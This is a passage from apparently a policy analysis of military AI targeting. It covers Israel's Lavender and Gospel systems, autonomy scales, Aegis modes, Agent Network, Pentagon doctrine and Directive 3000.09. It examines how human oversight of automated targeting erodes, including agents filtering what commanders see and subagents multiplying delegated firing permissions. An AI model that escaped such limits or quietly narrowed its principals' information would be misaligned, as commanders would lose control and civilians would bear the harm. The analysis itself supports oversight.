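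Abraham's sources disagree about how long the policy lasted. One remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service. Another said that the army bombed junior militants at home only in the first week or two, then stopped to save munitions. But other accounts say the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, around the time the second source said the bombing stopped. The officers may have served in different units or at different times. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully verify such claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

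If the 10% error rate is right and applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The real share may have been higher, because the check covered one sample and the threshold kept moving. A senior officer, identified only as B., told Abraham that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence staff. Pressure for more targets was loosening a limit meant to restrain it. The error rate also undermines the casualty limit. When the marked man is a civilian, the strike kills him and perhaps 20 others for no military advantage, but the estimate still treats his death as one.

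The number of civilians in each house was uncertain too. B. said that officers often couldn't tell whether a family was at home. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website that seemed to come from systems for tracking the population and projecting civilian harm. The population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm what the military used the data for. If officers relied on those figures after a million people had received orders to move, many estimates would have been too high or too low.

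Gospel is an Israeli system that proposes buildings as targets. Israel said that it finds targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, and by mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military says that operational and legal teams examine Gospel's suggestions. A source quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues said that staff had no time to study each target and that superiors judged them by how many they produced. If that is accurate, the number of targets produced had become a proxy objective.

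At that pace, a limit per strike does little to hold down the total. The New York Times also found that the military had removed its daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger, according to Dawn. Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Those strikes killed at least 2,040 people in under four weeks, although the count does not separate fighters from civilians.

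Media reports summarised by Human Rights Watch list "power targets" among Gospel's categories, meaning civilian structures that the military attacks to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Attacking a civilian building is unlawful even if nobody is inside, so no casualty limit could make these attacks lawful, and the category should have a hard block.

### Relaxing a limit during a war

Commanders need a way to change limits, because nobody can foresee a whole war. In the American system, officers sent requests to their superiors. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, described waking General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for an NCV of 15. Gersten told Defense Daily that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and each time left the decision to him. That record doesn't prove the approval was a formality, because having to wake a four-star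 general may have discouraged weak requests, and nobody can count the requests that officers never made.

The Israeli testimony describes much looser control in places. One source told Abraham that he had, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect he thought it was a serious decision, and he said senior levels didn't make such decisions. The software apparently accepted the names without a second officer's approval, a requirement that would have been easy to add.

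Written limits make violations easier to find. The rules governing a coalition strike at Hatra in Iraq included the line "NCV = 0", so US investigators could conclude that the strike had broken them, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. When a limit changes, the record should give the old and new values, who approved the change and why, and when the change expires. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can become the normal rule. The record should also include the estimated harm and, later, the best count of actual deaths, which would have answered Garlasco's complaint.

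Limits can also weaken while their numerical thresholds stay the same. Finkelstein (2025) writes in *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm Mitigation* that the Pentagon marked its civilian-harm programme and the programme's research centre for elimination in February 2025. Cutting the staff who study past strikes makes it harder to correct the estimates those thresholds rely on.

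### Limits that commanders can't override

The Israeli testimony is also the best argument for limits that nobody in the field can lift. Abraham's sources described grief, anger and superiors shouting for more targets in the weeks after the attack, and two of them used the word "revenge". Officials who set limits in calmer times can anticipate this and make the limits impossible to override in the field. Some rules, such as a ban on attacks aimed at civilians, can be fixed this way without any loss, because no officer may lawfully order such an attack.

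Deptula objects that fixed limits help an enemy who learns them. Fighters can put a rocket launcher beside a mosque, as Deptula says Iraqi forces did with anti-aircraft missiles, and a program with an absolute exclusion zone around mosques will never propose a strike there. It would therefore miss Deptula's solution at the time, which was to drop bombs filled with concrete that destroy what they hit but don't explode. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, support meaningful human control, but argue that restraint would disadvantage only Western countries unless they could verify that rivals had accepted similar limits.

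When officers have time, a lock on planning software restricts them less than it seems to. If the program is locked against proposing strikes near a mosque, they can still plan one by hand, with a lawyer in the room. People then handle the unusual case instead of the machine, and they probably should. It would therefore be sensible to lock the rules that the law makes absolute, and to let a senior officer lift the others for a limited time and on the record.

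Air defence crews have little time to decide whether to override a constraint. Suppose a battery is blocked from firing into a civilian air corridor, and an enemy who has discovered this sends a missile down the corridor. If the crew can't lift the block, the missile gets through. If they can, they have perhaps twenty seconds to decide whether the object on the radar is a missile or an airliner.

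## Granting autonomy layer by layer

The time a ship's crew has to decide how to respond to a missile depends partly on how far away the ship's radar can detect it. An antenna 20 metres up can't detect a missile flying 5 metres above the sea until it comes over the horizon, about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile would reach the ship in about a minute and a half, and at 900 metres per second in about half a minute. Staff planning the next day's supply convoys have all night. The same autonomy level would probably be wrong for at least one of these jobs.

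### Ten levels and four functions

The oldest widely used way to describe autonomy comes from the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their 1978 scale runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
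| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people |

Some steps up the scale change much more than others. Moving from level 5 to level 6 turns an operator's silence from a refusal into consent. Suppose an air-defence program raises 100 false alarms, and the operators answer 60 in time, all correctly. At level 5 the program holds fire on the other 40, but at level 6 it shoots at them. If the 100 alarms were real missiles instead, level 5 would leave 40 unopposed.

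The scale also treats the computer as if it had a single job. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split that job into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They advised designers to consider first how a proposed level would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

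A single number per system hides these differences. One program could be at level 9 for the first two functions and level 1 for the others, so it searches and interprets everything unaided, and a person makes the decision and acts on it. A second program could have these levels reversed, so an analyst supplies the information, and the program decides whether to attack and carries out the attack. Both average 5, but with the first, a commander may never see an important report, while the second can kill people without human approval.

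In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. It argued that they focus designers on the computer rather than on how people and computers work together. It wanted designers to specify whether a person or a computer performs each function, and to let this vary with the command echelon and the phase of the mission. For example, an operator might reasonably let a drone choose its own route across an empty sea but want to approve every turn over a town.

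### A grid of functions and layers

The four functions and the command layers together make a grid. Here is one for an imaginary fleet:

| | Acquire information | Analyse it | Choose an action | Carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leadership | Officials choose the sources | Software summarises reports | People only | People only |
| Theatre command | An agent searches approved sources | The agent estimates enemy plans | The agent offers several plans | Staff issue the orders |
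| Ship | The radar searches automatically | Software labels each object | Software recommends, and the captain can allow automatic choice against missiles | The system fires on approval, or automatically within the captain's allowance |
| Interceptor | The seeker searches automatically | Software tracks the target | It can't switch targets | It steers and detonates by itself |

The cells show what a system is permitted to do, which is often less than it can do. Just Security points out that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing their link, but operators still flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their own flight paths if the signal failed. Ukraine had thus given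 the drones much more autonomy in carrying out an attack than in choosing its target.

Most systems operate at only one or two layers, so they don't need all sixteen entries in the grid, though filling it in still takes work because a large force has many systems. An officer's name matters most beside the cells where software acts without approval or discards information before anyone sees it.

### Aegis

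Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, has worked this way for decades. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how a ship's captain and crew prepare "doctrine statements" before a deployment, which are rules for how the system treats objects on the radar based on properties such as speed, altitude and bearing. The crew also chooses how much of the engagement to automate. In manual mode, people direct each engagement. Two intermediate modes automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before anything fires. In Auto-Special, the most automatic mode, Aegis fires at whatever meets the criteria unless the crew stops it.

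Each layer limits the autonomy delegated to the system. Higher headquarters set the rules of engagement, the captain writes statements that must comply with them, and the crew turns a mode on when the threat calls for it. A captain who expects sea-skimming missiles can therefore decide in harbour, with time to think, how the ship will respond when it has only thirty seconds to act. The captain can return to manual mode when the danger passes.

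The arrangement suits open water and a distinctive threat, because few harmless objects fly towards a warship at 300 metres per second just above the waves. Writing a statement that covers missiles and excludes everything else would be much harder for an air-defence battery beside a city airport.

Human approval doesn't remove the danger either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its captain authorised the launch. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Crews can also trust a machine too much, as they arguably did when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

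### Orders signed in advance

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposes extending this sort of advance decision to other autonomous systems through an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the medical directive in which patients record the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would authorise actions in advance for a period when people can't usefully intervene because events move too fast, too many machines are acting at once, or a mission is so slow that operators stop paying attention.

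The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and simulation specialists. In simulation, they would slow down a cyber defence until people could follow each decision, and speed up an undersea patrol that lasts months. They would use the results to write trigger conditions and lists of permitted and prohibited actions. The directive should also cover failures to act, for example by specifying whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat should help it and so give away its own position. When communications return, the system would transmit a record of what it did.

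Devitt suggests that the commander who signs must know the system intimately, while more senior commanders need a summary of its key decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it. This would have helped with the lorry strike, where the programme office and the contractor knew things the brigade commander didn't. The proposal offers a method but leaves the limits to each country and mission.

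The medical comparison is limited because patients who sign directives mostly accept risks to themselves, while commanders would be accepting risks for other people, who have no say. Doctors can also notice when a directive makes no sense in the circumstances. A machine following trigger conditions may not detect this, so a military directive needs a safe default for cases its writers didn't foresee.

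In September 2026, researchers at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology proposed permissions that vary with an agent's job. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, distinguish four types of employment:

| Employment | What the agent may do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Query and combine non-sensitive logistics, financial and maintenance data fairly freely | Anything that directly affects operational systems |
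| Strategic | Produce analyses and scenarios from consolidated intelligence | All decisions, which belong to general officers and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Correlate theatre data and propose courses of action | Approval by the operational commander |
| Tactical | Read sensors in near-real time, raise alerts and make suggestions | Any action that affects weapons |

A human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. This rule is a sensible starting point for language-model agents, which Braga and colleagues note become less reliable on long tasks. If it applied to all software, though, it would forbid the automatic mode on an Aegis ship, because it allows the least autonomy at the weapons layer, where there is the least time to decide. Different levels of autonomy are easier to defend by function and target than by layer. A fixed rule about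 fast, low objects is much easier to test than an agent that reads messages and uses them to assess threats.

Granting agents freedom in the administrative tier also requires some care. Even if an agent only writes reports, a planner may send a battalion forward because the agent wrongly reported that an ammunition depot was full.

### Agent Network

At the theatre level, the United States has gone beyond proposals. The Department of War's June 2026 launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir supplies the underlying command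 software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies software for coordinating agents.

The Department of War promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding. It also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The department didn't specify in its announcement who will do the testing, what error rate would halt the project or whether one agent may start another.

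In the grid, Agent Network has wide freedom to acquire and analyse information, some influence over the choice of action, and officially no power to carry one out. Its scope could still grow. The digital office (CDAO) describes the project as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Agents could assist with execution without firing anything, for instance by sending an approved target to the nearest aircraft. But that would add an entry to the grid's last column, which covers carrying out actions, and somebody should have to approve the change.

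The number of agents is a separate problem, because a department can't withdraw permissions from agents it doesn't know it has. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official outside the programme described enthusiasm for letting people across the department build their own agents, and said that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge. The article adds that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

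### Decision rights that nobody granted

Suppose a commander asks an agent where a battalion should cross a river. The agent checks satellite images, bridge records and enemy positions, and recommends three crossings. It doesn't open an aid agency's report that 400 displaced people are camped beside one of them. The commander has formal authority over the decision, but chooses the crossing beside the camp without knowing the camp is there.

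In a human headquarters, deciding what the commander needs to know is a recognised power. US commanders approve lists of critical information requirements, which guide what their staffs collect. The AI agent acquired part of that power when somebody gave it a goal and access to several databases. Each permission may have been proper, but permission to read a report doesn't normally include authority to decide that the commander needn't hear about it.

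Human staff overlook reports too, but a commander learns a particular officer's habits, and that officer's blind spot affects only one headquarters. If the same agent serves the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, all three may miss the same kind of report. Richard and colleagues add that developers can introduce subagents after a system is certified, so testers may never have examined the agent that chooses the sources.

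Braga and colleagues would restrict each agent to the tools and data its role requires, and measure how often its recommendations come with a complete chain of evidence. The chain would let the commander check the satellite images behind a recommended crossing, but even a complete chain would omit any report the agent never opened. A grant of autonomy should therefore also list the sources the agent must consult, and the display should show which of them it skipped.

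### The change to targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has also changed how its doctrine describes the human role. On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported on a revised version of *Joint Targeting*, which the department had approved in April but not published. According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a human operator initiates each action under existing procedures, while the revision envisages systems in which AI starts some steps under human supervision. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

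Wondrasek goes too far in reading that phrase as the end of the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. Targeting has many steps, and software can initiate a satellite search, a damage estimate or a request for a drone without attacking anything. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools don't select and strike targets autonomously. But the official was describing present tools, and the doctrine concerns future ones, so the denial doesn't settle how much AI may eventually initiate.

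A grid would have made the change clearer. If "actions" means searches, the revision raises autonomy only in the first column, which is fairly unremarkable. If it includes engagements, an operator who used to approve each shot would now have to intervene to stop one. Silence would then allow the shot instead of preventing it, which is also the difference between levels 5 and 6. According to Wondrasek, the text also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but gives no ethical guidelines for resolving them.

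Doctrine guides commanders but doesn't replace the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is under separate review. It still matters because staffs base their training and procedures on it. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the U.S. Air Force's targeting publication now incorporates updates from the joint one.

A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from operations. That is a reasonable way to write doctrine, but two months passed before the public learned that the human role had changed. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), warned that the executive branch can "quietly" revise Pentagon directives too.

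### How small grants add up

None of these grants has to be large for software to end up making most of the choices. Suppose perception software examines 1,000 objects and passes on 100. A ranking program cuts these to 10, and a planning agent presents 3 to an officer, who picks one. Each tool only narrowed a list, which is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The share that reaches the officer is

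$$\frac{100}{1000} \times \frac{10}{100} \times \frac{3}{10} = \frac{3}{1000}.$$

The officer has judged 3 of the 1,000 objects, and software has made the decision on the other 997. The three tools may belong to different programme offices, and each office can truthfully report that its product leaves the decision to somebody else.

The officer can still prevent some errors, since a careful look may reveal that one of the three objects is a farm lorry. But it won't reveal that the first tool discarded a launcher, or that destroying a different target would have brought the same advantage with fewer civilian deaths. If each of the three tools has a 90% chance of keeping the best option, and their errors are independent, that option reaches the officer with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. If all three were trained on the same data and miss the same cases, the probability could be as high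 as 90%, but a second tool would then be a poor check on the first.

Staff can examine a random sample of the rejects. If they look at 50 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 6%, which still allows roughly 60 wrong rejections among the 997. A sample of 300 with no mistakes would lower that to about 10. The headquarters has to decide whether this is worth the analysts' time.

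The US war on Iran involved a sequence like this. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, and AI tools helped combine intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting, but that AI changed how it worked. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", CNN reported. Both statements can be true when an officer picks one target from three that AI has proposed.

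A high volume of targets can shift decisions to software without any new grant of autonomy. GZERO Media (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. The system draws on more than 179 data feeds and could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson says the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. If 20 analysts each spent ten hours a day on checks, the increase would cut their time per target from 12 minutes to less than two and a half, without changing their formal authority.

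### What a grant should contain

American law won't supply the missing limits. CNN reports that it makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI. The limits therefore have to be in the grant itself, and a vague grant leaves them to the software. Here is how a captain might tighten an order for automatic missile defence:

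| Term | Vague version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Air defence | Assign interceptors and fire them, with a limit of six |
| Area | The operating area | Within 25 km of the ship and outside the civilian air corridor |
| Duration | Until further notice | Four hours, renewable by the captain |
| Target class | Hostile objects | Objects below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres per second and closing on the ship |
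| Withdrawal | When appropriate | Return to human approval if the radar develops a fault, an aircraft declares an emergency nearby or the captain orders it |
| Passing on | Not mentioned | No transfer to another ship, program or subagent |

The numbers are only illustrative, but each term serves a purpose. The target class leaves out slow attack drones, for instance. The captain could include them by lowering the minimum speed, but the class would then also cover helicopters and light aircraft. Slow drones also leave more time to decide, so a separate grant that requires approval may suit them better. The scattered tank formation raises the same problem over land, where a class that was clear at launch can become vague within twenty minutes.

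Duration matters because small risks accumulate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour that an innocent aircraft meets every criterion. Over four hours the risk is about 0.4%. Over 30 days it is

$$1 - 0.999^{720} \approx 51\%.$$

Renewing a four-hour grant 180 times would create the same risk, so the expiry helps only if the captain sometimes lets the grant lapse. A captain has good reason to do so when no enemy is within range.

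Withdrawal conditions should also cover lost communications, because a drone that has lost contact can't receive an order to stop. Designers can make it return home, continue only against the target a person selected, or search for another target. Each option is defensible in some setting, and the grant of autonomy should state which one applies, so that the commander can see it.

The term on delegation matters most for agents, because they can create subagents in seconds. If an agent with permission to fire six interceptors gives a copy of that permission to each of three subagents, they can fire eighteen between them. The parent should have to divide the six. Otherwise the subagents can together exceed the parent's limit, as the teams with the shared compensation budget exceeded theirs. A subagent also shouldn't have a larger area, longer duration or broader target class than its parent,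 and its authority should end when the parent's does.

### How far to delegate

Supporters of wider delegation have three main arguments: speed, lost communications and mass. The strongest evidence about speed concerns staff work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This is a large saving in labour, but it doesn't show whether the targeting was accurate. Commanders also worry about rivals. Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general, told Schogol that adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically.

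Lost communications are a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack by itself, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly do both. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence, which describes it as an autonomous munition that operates where jamming cuts the operator's link. A drone with only last-mile autonomy, which finishes the attack after an operator chooses the target, also copes with jamming near the target. It will waste some flights, because the link may fail before the operator finds a target, or the target may disappear. A commander who accepts those wasted flights keeps a person responsible for choosing the target.

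The argument from mass depends on how many machines need a pilot at once. Wondrasek writes that Ukraine launches up to 9,000 drones a day. If each takes half an hour to pilot, that is 4,500 pilot-hours, or about 560 pilots working eight-hour shifts. A large army can find that many. If all 9,000 drones had to attack in the same half-hour, the army would need 9,000 pilots, and delegation would be much harder to avoid.

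Opponents worry about the decision to fight as well as the conduct of the fighting. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that taking humans out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill people and therefore to go to war. That prediction is hard to test, but it gives political leaders a reason to take an interest in grants of autonomy made far below them. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

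It matters whether the enemy or the headquarters creates the time pressure. If the ship's crew has thirty seconds to respond to an incoming missile, it cannot extend them. A headquarters that receives attack options within seconds can usually spend an hour on them, unless the enemy is about to move or shoot. If software saves five hours of staff work, the commander can use some of that time for checking or all of it for more strikes. Wondrasek quotes the revised targeting doctrine's aim to "increase the tempo of operations", which favours more strikes.

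Wide grants of autonomy also become harder to withdraw as people get used to them. After a targeting staff has shrunk from 2,000 to 20, a commander who loses confidence in the software can't simply return to the old method, because the people who knew it have gone. To keep that option, the military has to pay and train some of them to do work the software normally does, and any estimate of what delegation saves should include that cost.

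## Getting a system approved under national and international rules

A captain can narrow a weapon's permission to operate autonomously or let it lapse, but only after somebody has allowed the weapon aboard. For most American weapons, that approval comes through ordinary testing and purchasing. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. Directive 3000.09 specifies which weapons need this senior review.

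### Which weapons need senior review

The answer depends on a weapon's purpose as well as its technology. Under the Department of Defense's rules, some typical systems would come out like this:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks targets for an officer | No, it isn't a weapon system | No |
| Malware that picks its own targets | No, cyber capabilities are outside it | No |
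| Sea mine | No | No |
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator picked | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's missile defence that fires by itself while the crew can stop it | Yes | No, because it is supervised local defence |
| Automatic jammer aimed at radars | Yes | No, because its force is non-lethal, non-kinetic and aimed at equipment |
| Drone that attacks any enemy tank it finds in an area | Yes | Yes, twice |

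The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The exemption for local defence applies only if an operator can step in, the target is equipment and not a person, and the weapon is intercepting an attack that is urgent or too large to handle one missile at a time. The weapon must also be protecting a base with people in it or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

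The automatic mode on an Aegis ship seems to meet these conditions. But an airliner also counts as equipment, so the exemption can cover a weapon that could kill hundreds of people by shooting one down by mistake. The best reason for the exemption is that crews have used such weapons for decades and sometimes can't defend themselves any other way. The exemption also depends on how the weapon is used, so a commander who wanted to use the same system to attack trucks inland would need specific approval.

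Counter-drone weapons will make this exemption more important. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for these weapons. Many of the weapons probably already qualify as supervised local defence, so senior review is unlikely to be the main cause of the delays.

### Signatures, changes and waivers

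Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. The two reviews cover similar ground, but one deals mainly with plans and the other with results:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
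|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, including against enemy countermeasures |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in data, use and environment |
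| Correction | No separate requirement | Engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to fix unintended behaviour |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A team may already have a working demonstrator by the earlier review, which comes before formal development. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review in others. Fielding covers any weapon available for operational use, including a prototype, so a service can't avoid review by labelling a drone experimental and sending it to war.

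The development review deals most directly with a system's objective and constraints. The three officials must verify that its "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to non-targets, and that the weapon will finish an attack within the area and time its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or get more input from the operator. But the directive sets no ratio between missed targets and wrong flags. Under it, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. Because the directive doesn't define those levels, the strict and loose settings of a vehicle-recognition program could both pass. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could fill this gap.

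An approved weapon needs both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside its original approval. A tank-hunting drone approved for the desert would probably need new reviews if it were sent into a city or if artillery were added to its target list. Monthly retraining of its recognition network is harder to classify, and much depends on how broadly officials worded the approval. For example, "armoured vehicles in open country" allows many updates. The service that owns the weapon also has to decide whether to submit it for review, and a working group of officials can advise on this only if asked.

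In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy defense secretary for a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for the waiver. A waiver lifts only the senior review, so the service must still test the weapon, obtain a legal review and design it to allow human judgment.

### Where decision support and agents fall

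The directive covers only weapons, so it leaves out most of the software now in dispute. According to NOTUS, Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war on Iran. That use came under scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't clear that Claude contributed to the mistake. But the directive doesn't require senior review for a language model that helps plan strikes or for a database of targets.

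The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. So as far as outsiders can tell, the American military uses its most capable models only in software the directive doesn't cover.

An agent could still come under the directive if engineers connected it closely enough to a weapon. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need to work. If an agent picks a target and passes it straight to a drone, which attacks, the two together select and engage targets without an operator, so they would very likely count as an autonomous weapon.

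If an officer has to click "approve" between the agent and the drone, the drone counts as semi-autonomous, because an operator selected its target, and the agent counts as office software. No senior official has to review either, even if the officer spends twenty seconds on each target, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender's suggestions. The directive requires controls that help operators make informed decisions, but this applies to the weapon's own controls, not to the agent that chose which targets to show.

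CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and updating the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match. This would cover the agent, but it could also cover dozens of other programs, from weather forecasting to satellite scheduling. The three senior Pentagon officials responsible for approval wouldn't have time to re-approve all of them whenever a supplier updates a model. It would be more practical to review only the functions that rank or select targets, and to approve a range of settings for each.

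### Why "appropriate" has no definition

Every weapon under the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", whether or not it goes to senior review. The directive doesn't define the phrase, and the vagueness is deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term", because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

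This is a good reason not to write one rule for both a ship with thirty seconds to respond and a drone whose operator has ten minutes, but it doesn't justify leaving the phrase undefined for each weapon. The three officials could write down which decisions a person must make about a particular weapon, what information that person needs, and how much time they should have. Testers could then check the weapon against the terms of its approval. At present, two reviewers could approve the same drone with quite different ideas of what its operator is supposed to do, and the operator might share neither.

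### The revision due in September

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, which also restricts vendors' control over military AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no revised directive is public, so people outside the government can't tell whether anything has changed.

A revision could exist without the public knowing. The law requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it doesn't require a public announcement. Two months passed this year before the public learned about the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, although the annex covers national security AI in general.

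The White House wants the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The update must also fit the memorandum's general policies, including faster adoption, reliability and accountable commanders. The memorandum doesn't include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon could therefore keep the phrase, define it or drop it and still follow the president's instructions, as long as commanders remained in charge.

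Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth asking what the Pentagon was considering, and had received no reply when NOTUS published its article in June. A defence official told the outlet that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive has never required this, and if the officials rewriting the policy share the misunderstanding, they might think they are preserving an existing requirement.

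Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, is less concerned. He told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology and that the military will want reliable weapons. His point about reliability is plausible for failures that endanger the troops using a weapon, but it is less reassuring about wrong flags, which mostly harm other people.

NSPM-11 also requires annual reviews, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, so a yearly review seems reasonable. But a weapon can take several years to develop, so its builders might face one standard at the development review and another at the review before fielding. Frequent revisions would be easier to follow if the Pentagon published each version with its changes marked.

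### What Congress has proposed

So far Congress has mainly demanded information. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to it annually on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, with the last report due by the end of 2029. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (*The NDAA*, 2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in that act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. They explain that the annual defence authorisation act attracts AI proposals because it is one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year.

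Several proposals in 2026 went further:

- Senator Chris Coons's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would put planning and oversight of autonomous weapons and AI purchases into permanent law. It isn't an anti-autonomy bill, since its stated policy is to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, subject to safeguards.
- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* deals with military AI more generally. It defines an autonomous weapon in the directive's words.
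- The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence authorisation act would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also restrict AI in nuclear decisions and in tracking constitutionally protected groups, turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress.

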